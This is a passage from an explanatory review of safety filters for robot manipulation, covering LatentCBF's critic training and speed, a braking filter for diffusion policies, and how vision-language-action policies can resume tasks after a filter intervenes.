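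The method needs a critic that can rank many slightly different actions. Without the penalty that smooths the margin function, LatentCBF succeeded in only 38% of trials, no better than switching. The critic must also be trained on actions that a policy trained only for safety would never take, so half of its training rollouts came from a task policy. In a separate test with a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, a version trained without those rollouts behaved erratically and spilled candy in 20% of trials.

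The filter also had to be fast. It evaluates each action directly with the critic, which takes about 10 milliseconds for 7,600 candidates. Running the world model on each candidate instead exhausted the graphics card's memory at 50 candidates.

LatentCBF has no uncertainty term. From the mixed start, it sometimes pushed the arm into positions the task policy had not seen in training, and the policy then failed to lift the bag. Nakamura and colleagues name uncertainty estimation as a next step. Adding UNISafe's penalty to LatentCBF might keep the robot nearer to familiar states, but might also leave the filter with fewer actions to choose from.

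### Helping the task policy resume

One reason tasks went unfinished in both the block-pulling results and Cao and Bansal's simulation is that the task policy could not continue after the filter intervened. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a filter for diffusion policies that only slows the robot down along the path it was already going to take. The robot still passes through positions that the policy expects, so the policy can carry on afterward. In simulation and in three real tasks near people, the filter kept success rates up. It outperformed reactive methods, which change the robot's motion, by up to 68% in task success.

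Braking works well when the danger passes with time, as when a person walks out of the way. It is less useful when the path is unsafe. A robot that lifts a bag of candy by the wrong corner will spill it at any speed. Römer and colleagues verify safety by computing the set of positions the robot could reach, rather than by learning a value function from imagined rollouts, so their guarantees don't carry over to a latent filter.

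Another option is to train the task policy to handle interruptions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A safety filter changes which states the robot visits, so a model trained only on ordinary demonstrations may perform poorly after an intervention. Researchers can't collect demonstrations from exactly the right states in advance, because those states depend on the policy, the filter and the environment together.

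The paper proposes collecting more diverse demonstrations. It proves that if these match the filtered robot's states more closely than ordinary demonstrations do, adding any share of them brings the training data closer to those states. For example, if the ordinary demonstrations are at a distance of 0.6 from the filtered robot's states and the diverse ones at 0.4, by a measure such as total variation distance, an equal mixture is at most 0.5 away. Closer data make it more likely that the policy was trained on situations like the one it faces after an intervention, but they don't guarantee that it will finish the task.

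With UNISafe, the same demonstrations could also be added to the training data for the world model and its ensemble. The filter would then be less uncertain about the states that follow an intervention, and less likely to interrupt the robot again.
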